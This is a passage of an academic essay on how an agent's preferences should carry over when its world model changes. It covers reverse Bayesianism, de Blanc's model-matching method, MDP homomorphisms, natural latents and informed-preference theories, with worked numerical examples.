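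Karni and Vierø state their axioms as conditions on preferences, so these examples count against some of the preference axioms as well as the rule about probabilities. Before hearing about the party, the suspicious partner would rather win £100 if there is an affair than £100 if there is only a friendship. Afterwards, this preference may reverse. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) includes a theorem about a person who repeatedly draws objects of unknown kinds. The person's preferences between drawing one known object and another stay the same when a new kind appears if and only if the ratios of the probabilities also stay the same.

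Neither example counts against invariant risk preferences. The suspicious partner still prefers £100 to nothing, and a 60 per cent chance of £100 to a 50 per cent chance. They presumably still hope there is no affair. The only change is in how likely they think the affair is, which affects a bet on a state just as it affects an action.

The cinema example could be extended into an apparent counterexample to this axiom too. Suppose the customer used to prefer seeing a French thriller to seeing a German comedy, but reverses this preference when she realises French thrillers might be full of slang she can't follow. If "seeing a French thriller" was one of her old outcomes, she has reversed a preference between outcomes. A defender can reply that it was never a proper outcome, because Karni and Vierø's framework requires outcomes to be maximally specific. But the customer couldn't have known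 that her outcomes were too coarse until she thought of the slang.

### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani gives two examples that are harder to answer. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. It seems natural to make room for this new possibility by lowering the probabilities of Bob and the landlord equally.

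In the second, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of ½ each. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads should stay at ½, and all of Stonehenge's probability should come from the lion's.

| Old possibilities | New possibility | Ratio that should survive |
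|---|---|---|
| The landlord; Bob, the only known tenant | Another tenant | Landlord to Bob |
| Heads; a lion, the only known tails | Stonehenge | Heads to tails |

The examples have the same logical form but need opposite treatment, so Mahtani concludes that no purely formal restriction on the rule will get both right. Keeping every probability ratio fixed would be worse, because "Bob" and "a tenant" started with equal probabilities and would have to stay equal, which leaves no probability for the second tenant.

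Steele and Stefánsson allow that reverse Bayesianism may hold in the restricted setting for which Karni and Vierø designed it. The coin example seems to be a problem even there. If heads and the lion are the two known outcomes of a toss, Stonehenge is a third outcome that excludes both. Awareness consistency then keeps heads and the lion equally probable, so heads drops below ½ as soon as Stonehenge gets any probability. If you had listed the outcomes as heads and tails, Stonehenge would have subdivided tails without changing the probability of heads. Your old ranking of bets is the same under both descriptions, so it doesn't determine which to use. The mistake is about beliefs, but it comes from choosing whether the old lion's counterpart is a lion or tails in general.

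Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor would be only mildly surprised to learn of another tenant, while an old friend of Bob's would be astonished. These attitudes help determine how a person's probabilities should change, but they don't appear in a list of the probabilities the person consciously held.

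### What defenders reply

Some defenders of the rule might say that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once the surprise party is a possibility, so no old ratio has changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc. It would also mean that the rule prohibits almost nothing, because a defender could explain away any change by claiming that the old propositions no longer exist. The order-preservation test would have the same problem if an agent could deny that an old situation had a counterpart whenever it wanted to rank that situation differently.

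A better reply divides the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility without changing the ratios, then learns something that changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) formalises this separation and shows that beliefs measured after both steps can break the rule even if the agent followed it in the first. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would often be spontaneous and unjustified. The objection works well for the cinema customer, who has learned nothing new about the film. It is less convincing for another of their examples, in which physicists change their minds about the speed of light after they become aware of relativity and then accept it. Accepting the theory is a second step, and the physicists had evidence to justify it.

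Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead separates two stages, in which an agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the revised set. He argues that Mahtani's examples show the need for a theory of the first stage before anyone can state a rule for the second. This seems right about the coin example. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment, because growing awareness means becoming able to tell more possibilities apart. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the original theorem to discoveries that also make some old states impossible.

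More recent work covers agents who learn of a possibility from someone with an interest in telling them. For example, a builder might tell a client that there could be rock under the site. The client should ask what sort of builder would mention this, and the answer may change which of the costs the client already knew about seem likely. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses this difficulty and applies reverse Bayesianism only to possibilities that the newly aware party can't rule out. It also describes invariant risk preferences as an implicit assumption in the literature on games with unawareness.

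That axiom has drawn much less criticism than the rule about probabilities, but also less defence. The closest thing to an argument for it is in Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, which proposes that if you expect only your awareness to grow, you should not predict that your ranking of two actions will change. Suppose you prefer the beach to staying at home, but predict that you would prefer home if you could think of every kind of weather. You would then be willing to pay today to stop your wiser future self from staying at home, which seems irrational.

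You can satisfy this principle by changing your present ranking to match the one you predict, whereas the order-preservation test always defers to the earlier ranking. The principle also allows changes that you can't predict. Steele and Stefánsson exclude experiences that transform a person's basic values, as they suggest hallucinogenic drugs might. An agent that suspects a discovery will have that effect therefore can't use the principle to defend its old ranking.

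### Savage's small worlds

All these examples start with an agent whose beliefs and values are already known. But Karni and Vierø derive both from the agent's ranking, as Savage did, and the derivation can go wrong when the agent's model is too coarse.

Savage called a simplified model a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the difference between small and large worlds with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large one there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them. Savage thought his theory was strictly valid only in small worlds. According to *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), his ideal small world already takes every further consideration into account implicitly, so making one explicit could never change a choice. The paper rejects this ideal and accepts that such changes happen.

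Even a small world that never leads to a different choice can misrepresent the agent. For example, suppose a farmer thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. A sack of seed is worth 3 to her if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, and having no seed is worth 0 either way. Her small world includes both kinds of weather, but its only outcomes are "a sack" and "no sack", each with a single fixed value. An economist who knew only how she ranks bets in this small world would conclude that a sack is worth 1 and that the probability of rain is ¾.

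| Bet | Value in the full model | Value in the small world |
|---|---|---|
| A sack if it rains | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | ¾ × 1 = 0.75 |
| A sack if it stays dry | ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ¼ × 1 = 0.25 |
| A sack in either case | 2 | 1 |

Each value in the full model is twice the matching value in the small world, so all bets on seed, including those with gambles as prizes, have the same ranking in both models. The small-world ranking satisfies all five of Karni and Vierø's basic axioms, yet the farmer thinks the chance of rain is ½.

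In general, let P(s) be the agent's true probability for state s, and suppose that a prize x is worth m(s)·u(x) + k(s) in that state, with m(s) positive. The small-world ranking then satisfies the axioms, but the probabilities derived from it are proportional to P(s)·m(s). They are correct only if m(s) is the same in every state, so that the difference in value between any two prizes doesn't depend on the state. For the farmer, m is 3 in rain and 1 in dry weather. If the prizes' values depend on the state in any other way, the small-world ranking violates monotonicity, so the problem can at least be detected.

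Savage knew about the difficulty. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), he told the economist Robert Aumann that his own discussion of small worlds reflected his concern about giving outcomes the same utility in every state. Aumann and Jacques Drèze pointed out that without this assumption, a ranking no longer determines a unique set of probabilities.

The mistake does no harm while the farmer bets only on seed. Suppose she then discovers that she can bet for money, which is equally useful to her in any weather. Someone offers her a bet that costs 60p and pays £1 if it rains. If she translates her small-world ranking into a ¾ chance of rain and keeps that probability, as reverse Bayesianism recommends, she expects to gain 15p and accepts. By her real beliefs, she should expect to lose 10p. She has preserved every preference she had about seed, but she has mistaken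 part of the value of seed in wet weather for a belief about the weather.

The farmer could also discover the mistake by comparing seed with money. If a banknote is worth 2 to her in any weather, she prefers seed to the banknote when it rains and the banknote to seed when it stays dry. This violates monotonicity and shows that "a sack" should have been two outcomes, one for each kind of weather. The usual advice is to describe outcomes this finely from the start. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* cites the philosopher James Joyce (1999) for the view that an agent who doesn't fully know its outcomes has divided up the decision problem incorrectly. But the farmer couldn't tell from her choices about seed that she had done this, and an agent whose old ranking looks consistent just before its world model changes could be equally unable to tell.

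## Translating values by matching the structure of the two models

Karni and Vierø assume that an agent can recognise its old outcomes after a discovery. De Blanc wanted a procedure for an agent that can't, such as a robot whose old model contained coins and whose new model contains only particles. He proposed identifying situations by what the agent would observe in them and where its actions would lead. If a situation in the new model matches "coin in the jar" in both respects, the robot should give it the same utility. On this view, the agent doesn't have to aim at preserving its ranking of outcomes, because a good match between the models should preserve it.

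### De Blanc's method

De Blanc considers only finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of states that the agent cannot see directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensation. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the sensation depends only on the new state. Both the new state and the sensation can be partly random.

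A model with n states has an n × n transition matrix Tᵃ for each action a. Each column corresponds to a starting state and gives the probability of ending up in each state after the agent does a. The model also has an output matrix A, with one column per state giving the probability of each sensation in that state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. De Blanc assumes that both models have the same actions and sensations, because these belong to the agent's body and not to its theory of the world.

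The old utility function u covers only the old states. To extend it, de Blanc looks for a translation map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φ(i | j) is the probability that new state j corresponds to old state i. The new utility function is called the pull-back of the old one:

u′(j) = Σᵢ φ(i | j) u(i)

A new state that φ matches with a single old state gets that state's utility, and one that φ divides evenly between two old states gets the average of theirs. An average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged, so no new state can have a higher utility than the best old one. Under a pull-back, Columbus could value his new continent at most as highly as the best outcome he had thought of before sailing, whereas Karni and Vierø's axioms would let him give it any utility.

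De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled the states.
2. If the models have exactly the same structure, so that they are isomorphic, φ should be an exact one-to-one match.
3. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should nearly be such a match.

He admits that requirement 2 may look irrelevant, since an agent has no reason to switch to a model identical to its own. But it is a special case of requirement 3, which matters because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble it and therefore each other.

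To measure how close a match is, de Blanc adds a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse. Each model can then simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its new state into the old model, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back. The product φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ represents these steps and should be close to T₁ᵃ. The sensations should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁.

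De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution and q an approximation to it, then

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

This is zero when q equals p, and it grows as q gives less probability to what actually tends to happen. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

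(The terms for sensations follow de Blanc's written explanation because the matrices in his printed formula have the wrong sizes to be multiplied.) Utilities don't appear in this sum, so the agent works out which parts of the two models correspond without considering how much it cares about any of them.

### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and if it steps into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

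No exact match exists between the two corridors. The left ends look alike, so they must correspond. The cells one step to their right must then correspond too, so new cell two matches old cell two, and by the same reasoning new cell four matches old cell four. But old cell four is the right end of its corridor, while new cell four has another cell to its right.

So the agent needs an approximate match. De Blanc used a simple hill-climbing search, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave these maps, with probabilities in brackets where a cell has more than one match:

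| Cell | Where φ sends this new cell | Where φ⁻¹ sends this old cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old 1 | New 1 |
| 2 | Old 2 | New 1 (0.014), new 2 (0.715), new 3 (0.270) |
| 3 | Old 2 (0.503), old 3 (0.496) | New 1 (0.001), new 3 (0.283), new 4 (0.715) |
| 4 | Old 3 | New 5 |
| 5 | Old 4 | – |

Suppose the agent steps right from new cell one. In the new model, it always lands in new cell two. The path through the old model takes it to old cell one, then old cell two, and back to new cell two with a probability of 0.715. This column therefore adds −log 0.715, or about 0.34, to the total divergence.

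The agent in de Blanc's example assigned a utility of 1 to standing at the right end of the corridor and 0 to standing anywhere else. The pull-back gives 1 to the fifth cell and 0 to the others, which he considered the intuitive answer. He allowed, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might instead stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it expected.

A goal with so many ties doesn't test the method very hard. Suppose the old utilities were 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. The pull-back then gives the five new cells about 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. To apply the order-preservation test, the agent also needs counterparts for the old cells. If φ⁻¹ supplies them, the counterpart of old cell two is a gamble over three new cells, with an expected utility of

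0.014 × 0 + 0.715 × 1 + 0.270 × 1.495 ≈ 1.12

The table shows the result of this round trip for all four cells, and for another agent that dreads the left end and slightly prefers cell two to cell three.

| Old cell | Utility | After the round trip | Second agent's utility | After the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.12 | 1 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.85 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
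| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first agent keeps its ranking, but the second now prefers cell three to cell two. Its preference reverses because φ⁻¹ has a 1.4 per cent chance of sending old cell two to the left end. That chance loses the agent 1.4 points, and it had preferred cell two by only 0.1.

The problem is partly due to the search, which did not find quite the best maps. Moving that 1.4 per cent to new cell three would lower the total divergence. But better maps wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose φ⁻¹ sends old cell two to new cell two with probability 0.71 and to new cell three with probability 0.29, and φ splits new cell three evenly. If an agent's old utilities were 0.9, 1, 0 and 3, cell two would come back at 0.855, below cell one, reversing their original order.

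The bound on approximate translations shows which preferences are guaranteed to survive. If a round trip returns each old cell to itself with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and the best and worst old utilities differ by R, then no utility can move by more than δR, so any lead of more than 2δR survives. In de Blanc's corridor, δ is about 0.15. For utilities from 0 to 3, the bound protects every lead greater than 0.9, which covers them all. For the agent that dreads the left end, R is 103, and the bound protects only leads greater than about 31. A match that is good enough for prediction can therefore be far too loose for an agent with something terrible to avoid, and de Blanc's formula has no term that would tighten the match to reflect how strongly the agent dreads an outcome.

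The second agent can avoid this problem by choosing the most probable new cell as the counterpart of each old cell. The counterparts are then new cells one, two, four and five. The map φ sends each of these back to the right old cell with certainty, so all the old utilities are unchanged. New cell three becomes a new situation, with a utility about halfway between those of its neighbours.

### Why a definite match always passes

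This escape works for any definite match. Suppose that φ sends every new state to exactly one old state, and that every old state has at least one new state sent to it. For each old state i, choose a counterpart c(i) from among the new states that φ sends to i. The pull-back then gives

u′(c(i)) = u(φ(c(i))) = u(i)

Each old state i has the same utility as its counterpart c(i). So for all old states i and k, i ≽ k exactly when c(i) ≽′ c(k). Gambles also keep their order because the utilities are unchanged.

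The proof does not depend on how the states behave, so even a map that swaps the jar and the street passes the test, as long as the agent also takes its counterparts from that map. Passing is therefore no evidence that a definite map is right. An agent that translates its values by pull-back automatically preserves the order, so it needs some other reason to trust its map, which for de Blanc is that the map matches the structure of the two models.

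Both conditions in the proof matter. If the map misses an old state, that state has no counterpart and the test can't be applied to it. If the map sends several new states to one old state, the pull-back ranks them equally, which is awkward if the agent has reason to care about the difference between them.

### Two rooms and a switch

The structure of the two models can leave the choice of map between them completely open. For example, an old model might have two rooms, A and B, that look, sound and smell the same. The agent has one action, "switch", which takes it from either room to the other. Its utility is 1 in room A and 0 in room B. The agent then adopts a new model, which also has two indistinguishable rooms, X and Y, and the same action.

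| Translation | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is A, Y is B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X is B, Y is A | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both maps match the models perfectly, and each passes the order-preservation test with its own counterparts. But one would have the agent stay in X, and the other would have it stay in Y. The random starting point of a hill-climbing search would determine which map it settles on, and therefore the agent's values.

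The example also shows that requirements 1 and 2 can conflict. If φ depends only on structure, exchanging the labels X and Y can't change it, because the structure stays the same. So φ must treat X and Y alike. But under requirement 2, φ must be a one-to-one match between identical models, which means it has to treat X and Y differently. Here, structure can determine at most the pair of best maps.

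Real models are rarely this symmetrical. Even a blind agent can tell left from right in de Blanc's corridor, because both models share the action "left" and repeating it always leads to the same end. Larger models have more such clues. An agent might also know that it is currently in room A of the old model and room X of the new one. De Blanc's formula doesn't compare beliefs about the agent's current location, but one could add a term that does.

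People sometimes prefer one of two things that behave identically. A widow may want the ring her husband gave her rather than a perfect copy, even if nobody could tell her which was which. De Blanc can't easily dismiss such preferences as not worth preserving, because he rejects defining an agent's goals over its sensations alone. He wants agents to care about the environment itself, and the two rooms are different parts of it even though they behave identically.

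### Exact matches between decision problems

De Blanc took his criterion partly from computer science, where bisimulation is a standard way to show that two systems behave alike. Researchers use it to shrink Markov decision processes (MDPs), models of an agent that moves between states by acting and collects rewards. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, divide the states into blocks and call the division homogeneous if, for each action, all the states in a block have the same probability of moving to each block. The agent can then ignore differences between states in the same block. Their algorithm starts from any division, such as one by reward, and finds the coarsest homogeneous division that refines it.

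Suppose the corridor agent discovers that its four-cell corridor contains a lamp that flickers on and off by itself. The new model has eight states, one for each combination of cell and lamp setting. If the lamp never affects where a step takes the agent or what the agent sees of the walls, sorting the states by cell is homogeneous, and the old model is an exact simplification of the new one. The pull-back gives the right end the same utility whether the lamp is on or off.

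Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto made the idea more flexible in 2001 by letting actions correspond as well as states. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they adapted homomorphisms between finite state automata and built on Dean and Givan's methods. An MDP homomorphism consists of a map f from the states of a detailed model to those of a simpler one, and for each state s a map gₛ from actions to actions. Writing the simpler model with bars, the maps must satisfy two equations:

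r(s, a) = r̄(f(s), gₛ(a))

P̄(f(s′) | f(s), gₛ(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a), summed over all s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

One condition requires corresponding actions in the two models to earn equal rewards. The other requires the simpler model to give the right probability of landing in each group of detailed states.

Suppose a corridor of five cells has a reward at both ends. The agent can fold it in half, so that cells one and five become a single end cell, cells two and four become its neighbour, and "left" in one half corresponds to "right" in the other. The folded corridor has three cells and contains everything the agent needs to plan. If only the right end has a reward, the first equation fails and the agent can't fold the corridor.

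Ravindran and Barto proved that the best total reward an agent can expect from a state is the same in the detailed model and the simpler one, a result that *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) calls optimal value equivalence. An agent can therefore solve the simpler model and convert the solution into an optimal plan for the detailed one. When several detailed actions correspond to one simple action, Ravindran and Barto divide the simple action's probability evenly among them.

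All of this assumes that both models have rewards, but an agent in an ontological crisis has them only for the old model. The agent could define the new rewards as the pull-back of the old ones. The first equation then holds by definition, and only the second constrains the map. If the second equation holds, the old best plan remains a best plan, and the agent keeps its ranking of actions as well as its ranking of outcomes. This is because the new model agrees with every prediction the old one could make and only adds detail. The order-preservation test alone couldn't guarantee that the ranking of actions stays the same.

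But filling in rewards by pull-back can't rule out swapping the two rooms, because the rewards calculated from each map agree with that map. If the agent already knew that X had a reward of 1 and Y had a reward of 0, the first equation would rule out the swap.

A tiny change in a reward or transition destroys an exact homomorphism, as *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) points out. Exact homomorphisms are also stricter than planning requires. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) describes simplified models that meet its conditions for a useful abstraction, although no homomorphism or bisimulation connects them to the originals. For these reasons, Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, developed a version in which the equations need to hold only approximately.

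Taylor, Precup and Panagaden (2008) defined a distance between states that is zero exactly when a homomorphism could merge them. They proved that this distance limits how much the best achievable reward can differ between two states. De Blanc's divergence has no such guarantee, because his formula gives no more weight to an error that sends the agent to a dreaded cell than to an equally probable error that sends it somewhere harmless. A measure that limits differences in value can't treat those errors alike, so an agent that used one to translate its values would have a better chance of keeping its preference for cell two. But it would first need provisional rewards for the new states, so it might have to alternate between improving the map and recalculating the rewards.

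### Matches that come too easily

Researchers who study causation have found it hard to say when one model is a simplified version of another. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes an election in which 99 people vote on a proposal and the campaign for it can run two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each person's vote. The simple one has only the winner and the vote totals for three groups, such as young single people. A map τ from the detailed model to the simple one adds up the votes.

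A campaigner can predict the effect of an advertisement by running it in the detailed model and then adding up the votes, or by running it directly in the simple model. If the simple model is faithful, both routes give the same probabilities. This is like de Blanc's detour, except that the probabilities must match exactly instead of diverging slightly. An agent that used to think in terms of groups and cared only about the result could use τ to find the utility of any list of 99 individual votes.

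An earlier definition by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues required little more than this agreement between the two routes, and Beckers and Halpern show that it is too weak. Any two models, such as one of an election and one of a thunderstorm, can satisfy it if each is certain to be in one particular state and no interventions are allowed in either. We can then map every state of each model to the certain state of the other. Both routes agree, so each model counts as a simplification of the other, even if they have nothing in common.

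The example shows why an agent shouldn't match its models only on what has happened to it so far. If it has seen very little or tried very few actions, absurd maps will fit its experience perfectly. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the routes to agree in every possible set of background conditions, however improbable. They also require τ to reach every state of the simple model, and they let τ determine which interventions correspond. A pull-back passes the order-preservation test if τ reaches every state of the old model, so it passes whenever the old model is a simplification of the new one by their definition.

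The rooms remain a problem even under this stricter definition, since exchanging two states that behave identically changes no effect of any intervention.

Beckers and Halpern also discuss a case in which the outcomes correspond but some of the actions don't. The simple model describes an object near the ground by its kinetic and potential energy, and the detailed one by its mass m, speed v and height h. The map sends m, v and h to energies of ½mv² and 9.81mh. Fixing the object's mass corresponds to no intervention in the simple model, because an object of that mass can still have any pair of energies, given a suitable speed and height. Yet for an object with a speed and height of 1, doubling the mass doubles both energies. Beckers and Halpern therefore exclude interventions that set only the mass. An agent that cares about energy can still calculate the utility of every combination of mass,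 speed and height, but it can't use its old model to predict the effect of changing the mass.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) claim in *Natural Latents* to have found the conditions that guarantee a concept can be translated into any reasonable successor theory. It would be reassuring to know in advance that this holds for some concepts, such as the temperature that de Blanc's original agent tries to regulate.

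Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree about the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Each latent must fully account for the connection between the observables, so that once you know its value, knowing X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂ any further. They call this condition mediation. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure if and only if her latent also meets a second condition, redundancy, which means that you can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

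Temperature in a gas at equilibrium comes close. You can estimate it very precisely from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the detailed state of another some distance away.

In the exact case, a short proof shows that natural latents can be translated. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Since these two are always equal, they can be independent only if they are constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines a single value of Alice's, so Λᴬ = g(Λᴮ) for some function g.

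The converse also has a short proof. X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, so Bob might be using it as his latent. In that case, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's only if she can work it out from X₁. The same argument applies to X₂.

For an agent in an ontological crisis, Alice's latent belongs to the old model and Bob's to the new one. If the agent's old utility u depends only on a natural latent, the function g gives it a definite translation map, and its new utility for each value λ of Bob's latent is

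u′(λ) = u(g(λ))

This translation is a pull-back, so it passes the order-preservation test. The agent that regulates temperature only needs some variable in its quantum model that explains why separate chunks of gas go together, even if the model doesn't contain atoms.

The guarantee applies only if both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, but agents usually change models because the old one predicted something badly. Wentworth and Lorell allow the models to disagree about other observables, so the agent can look for two parts of the world that its old model got right. But there may be no natural latent over those parts, since an exact one exists only if the two are independent given some quantity that can be calculated from either. The theorem also doesn't specify g. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two people would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

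The guarantee also excludes the hardest cases. Redundancy fails for rooms A and B because nothing the agent observes depends on which room it is in. It also fails for the middle cells of the corridor if each observable is a single glance, because those cells look the same. De Blanc's method returns an answer in both cases, but its answer for the rooms is arbitrary.

Most interesting natural latents are approximate in practice, so the theorem gives only an approximate result for them. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two batches nearly always give the same result, and the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result. But this bound doesn't account for how much the agent cares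 about each state. A quantity that is almost a function of the new model's variables can still be wrong in a rare state that the agent dreads, as de Blanc's map was.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea to models with many latents, each of which contributes to its own subset of the observables. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with points that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. The position of a cluster is a latent shared by the points in it, and the position of a group is a latent shared by two clusters. If two models organise the points perfectly by Eisenstat's standard, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other together with the latents above it. This guarantee is weaker than a one-to-one match between latents, but it would cover an agent that cares about both clusters and groups.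 The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result.

In *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, Daniel C draws on natural latents for a related project. He proposes looking for concepts in the information shared by all the likely theories that fit an agent's observations, since only shared information can be relied on to survive the next change of theory. For example, someone who learns more about fundamental particles keeps much the same concept of a strawberry.

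Alfred Harwood, a participant in the dialogue, is not convinced. When he moves a chair to another room, he still relies on the intuition that things move when you shove them, even though he has learned modern physics. In his view, physics replaced the old concepts rather than preserving them, and he still uses them as an easy approximation. Daniel C replies that both descriptions are reasonable, but that anyone who needs a concept to keep working after the next discovery has to build it from what the theories share.

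Which description is right may depend on what the agent valued. If it wanted chairs because people can sit on them, the shared information is enough, because chairs hold people up in both theories. But if it wanted chairs to be solid all the way through, as they seem to be in everyday physics, a map could match every chair in the old model with something that behaves the same way in the new one and still not give the agent what it wanted.

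## Keeping only the rankings that did not rest on factual mistakes

An agent that translates its values by matching two models carries over its old ranking whether or not that ranking made sense. Sometimes the agent preferred one thing to another only because it had its facts wrong. Many philosophers and economists think such preferences should not be carried over, even if a translation that keeps them would pass the order-preservation test.

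### The gin and the petrol

The standard example comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams thought the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has one. If he drinks it, he acts rationally relative to his false belief.

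Suppose the man gives gin a utility of 1, water 0.5 and petrol −10, and is 99 per cent sure that the bottle holds gin. Drinking from it is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89

which beats water. Once he knows the truth, drinking from the bottle is worth −10 and he should take the water. His ranking of the two actions has to change, but his ranking of the outcomes can stay as it was, with gin above water and water above petrol.

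Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model of preference change, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *Preferences*, makes this exact. When an agent becomes certain of a proposition A, the new utility of any proposition X is the old utility of X and A together:

U_A(X) = U(A ∩ X)

The utilities of complete possible worlds never change. The man can refuse the petrol without changing his values, because he already assigned a utility of −10 to "I drink from the bottle and it holds petrol."

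A mistake can still affect the ranking of outcomes. Williams describes the man's desire in two ways, as a desire for gin or as a desire for what is in this bottle. The desire for gin is sound, but the bottle won't satisfy it. The man wants what is in the bottle only because he falsely believes it is gin. Williams holds that neither desire gives him a reason to drink from the bottle.

The result of a translation depends heavily on how the old model described the situation. If it listed "a glass of gin", the counterpart is a glass of gin, and under the new ranking he should leave the bottle alone. If it listed only "a glass from this bottle", without distinguishing what the bottle might contain, the obvious counterpart is a glass of petrol. A translation that ranks this glass above water then passes the test, even though acting on it would poison him.

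### When the mistake is part of the situation

The man could easily have told gin from petrol if anyone had raised the question. Another example involves villagers whose world model contains only two situations, "offering made, god pleased" and "no offering, god angry", with utilities of 10 and 0. They then adopt a model without gods, in which people can still slaughter goats on an altar but nobody receives them.

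If the old model had included godless worlds, the old ranking would have covered them, as Dai said of the believer who loses faith. This model didn't. Suppose the 10 points are the sum of two parts, the value g of pleasing the god and the value o of the offering itself, including the shared meal and the loss of the goat. The old utilities require only that g + o = 10, which leaves every possibility open:

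| Value of pleasing the god | Value of the offering itself | Ranking once there is no god |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Offering above no offering |
| 10 | 0 | Tie |
| 13 | −3 | No offering above offering |

Gambles don't help, since every gamble over the two old situations mixes the same two totals. The villagers would need a situation in which one part occurs without the other, such as an offering that leaves the god angry. If their old model had included such a situation and they had given it a utility of 2, the offering itself would be worth 2 and pleasing the god 8, assuming the two values add up.

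Without such a situation, de Blanc's method would probably keep the offering above no offering, because the same act leads to the same smoke and the same full stomachs in both models. Anyone who treats the order-preservation test as the only standard would agree. A follower of Williams would drop the preference if the villagers want to make offerings only because they believe in the god.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes a middle course. A devout Christian who stops believing in God may find that she still wants to help the poor, and may now base this goal on a moral theory of the common good or on decency. This is a realistic account of what people do, but it relies on the woman's sense, after the crisis, of which goals are still desirable, and the villagers' two numbers don't include that judgment. A last option is to say that a situation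 with a god in it has no counterpart in the new world model. The old ranking then does not cover offerings, and the case becomes part of the wider problem of valuing objects that don't exist.

### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to ask what the villagers would want if they knew the facts. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on errors, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons for action. Hills's *Why Prefer a System of Desires* explains that Smith's account draws on Williams's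 conditions about false beliefs.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives two examples of why actual desires seem a poor guide. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not desire it, even though they would love it. Loeb (1995) traces informed-preference theories to the intuitions that a person's good must be linked to what motivates her and that her fully informed motives are better than her uninformed ones. The order-preservation test accounts for only the first intuition.

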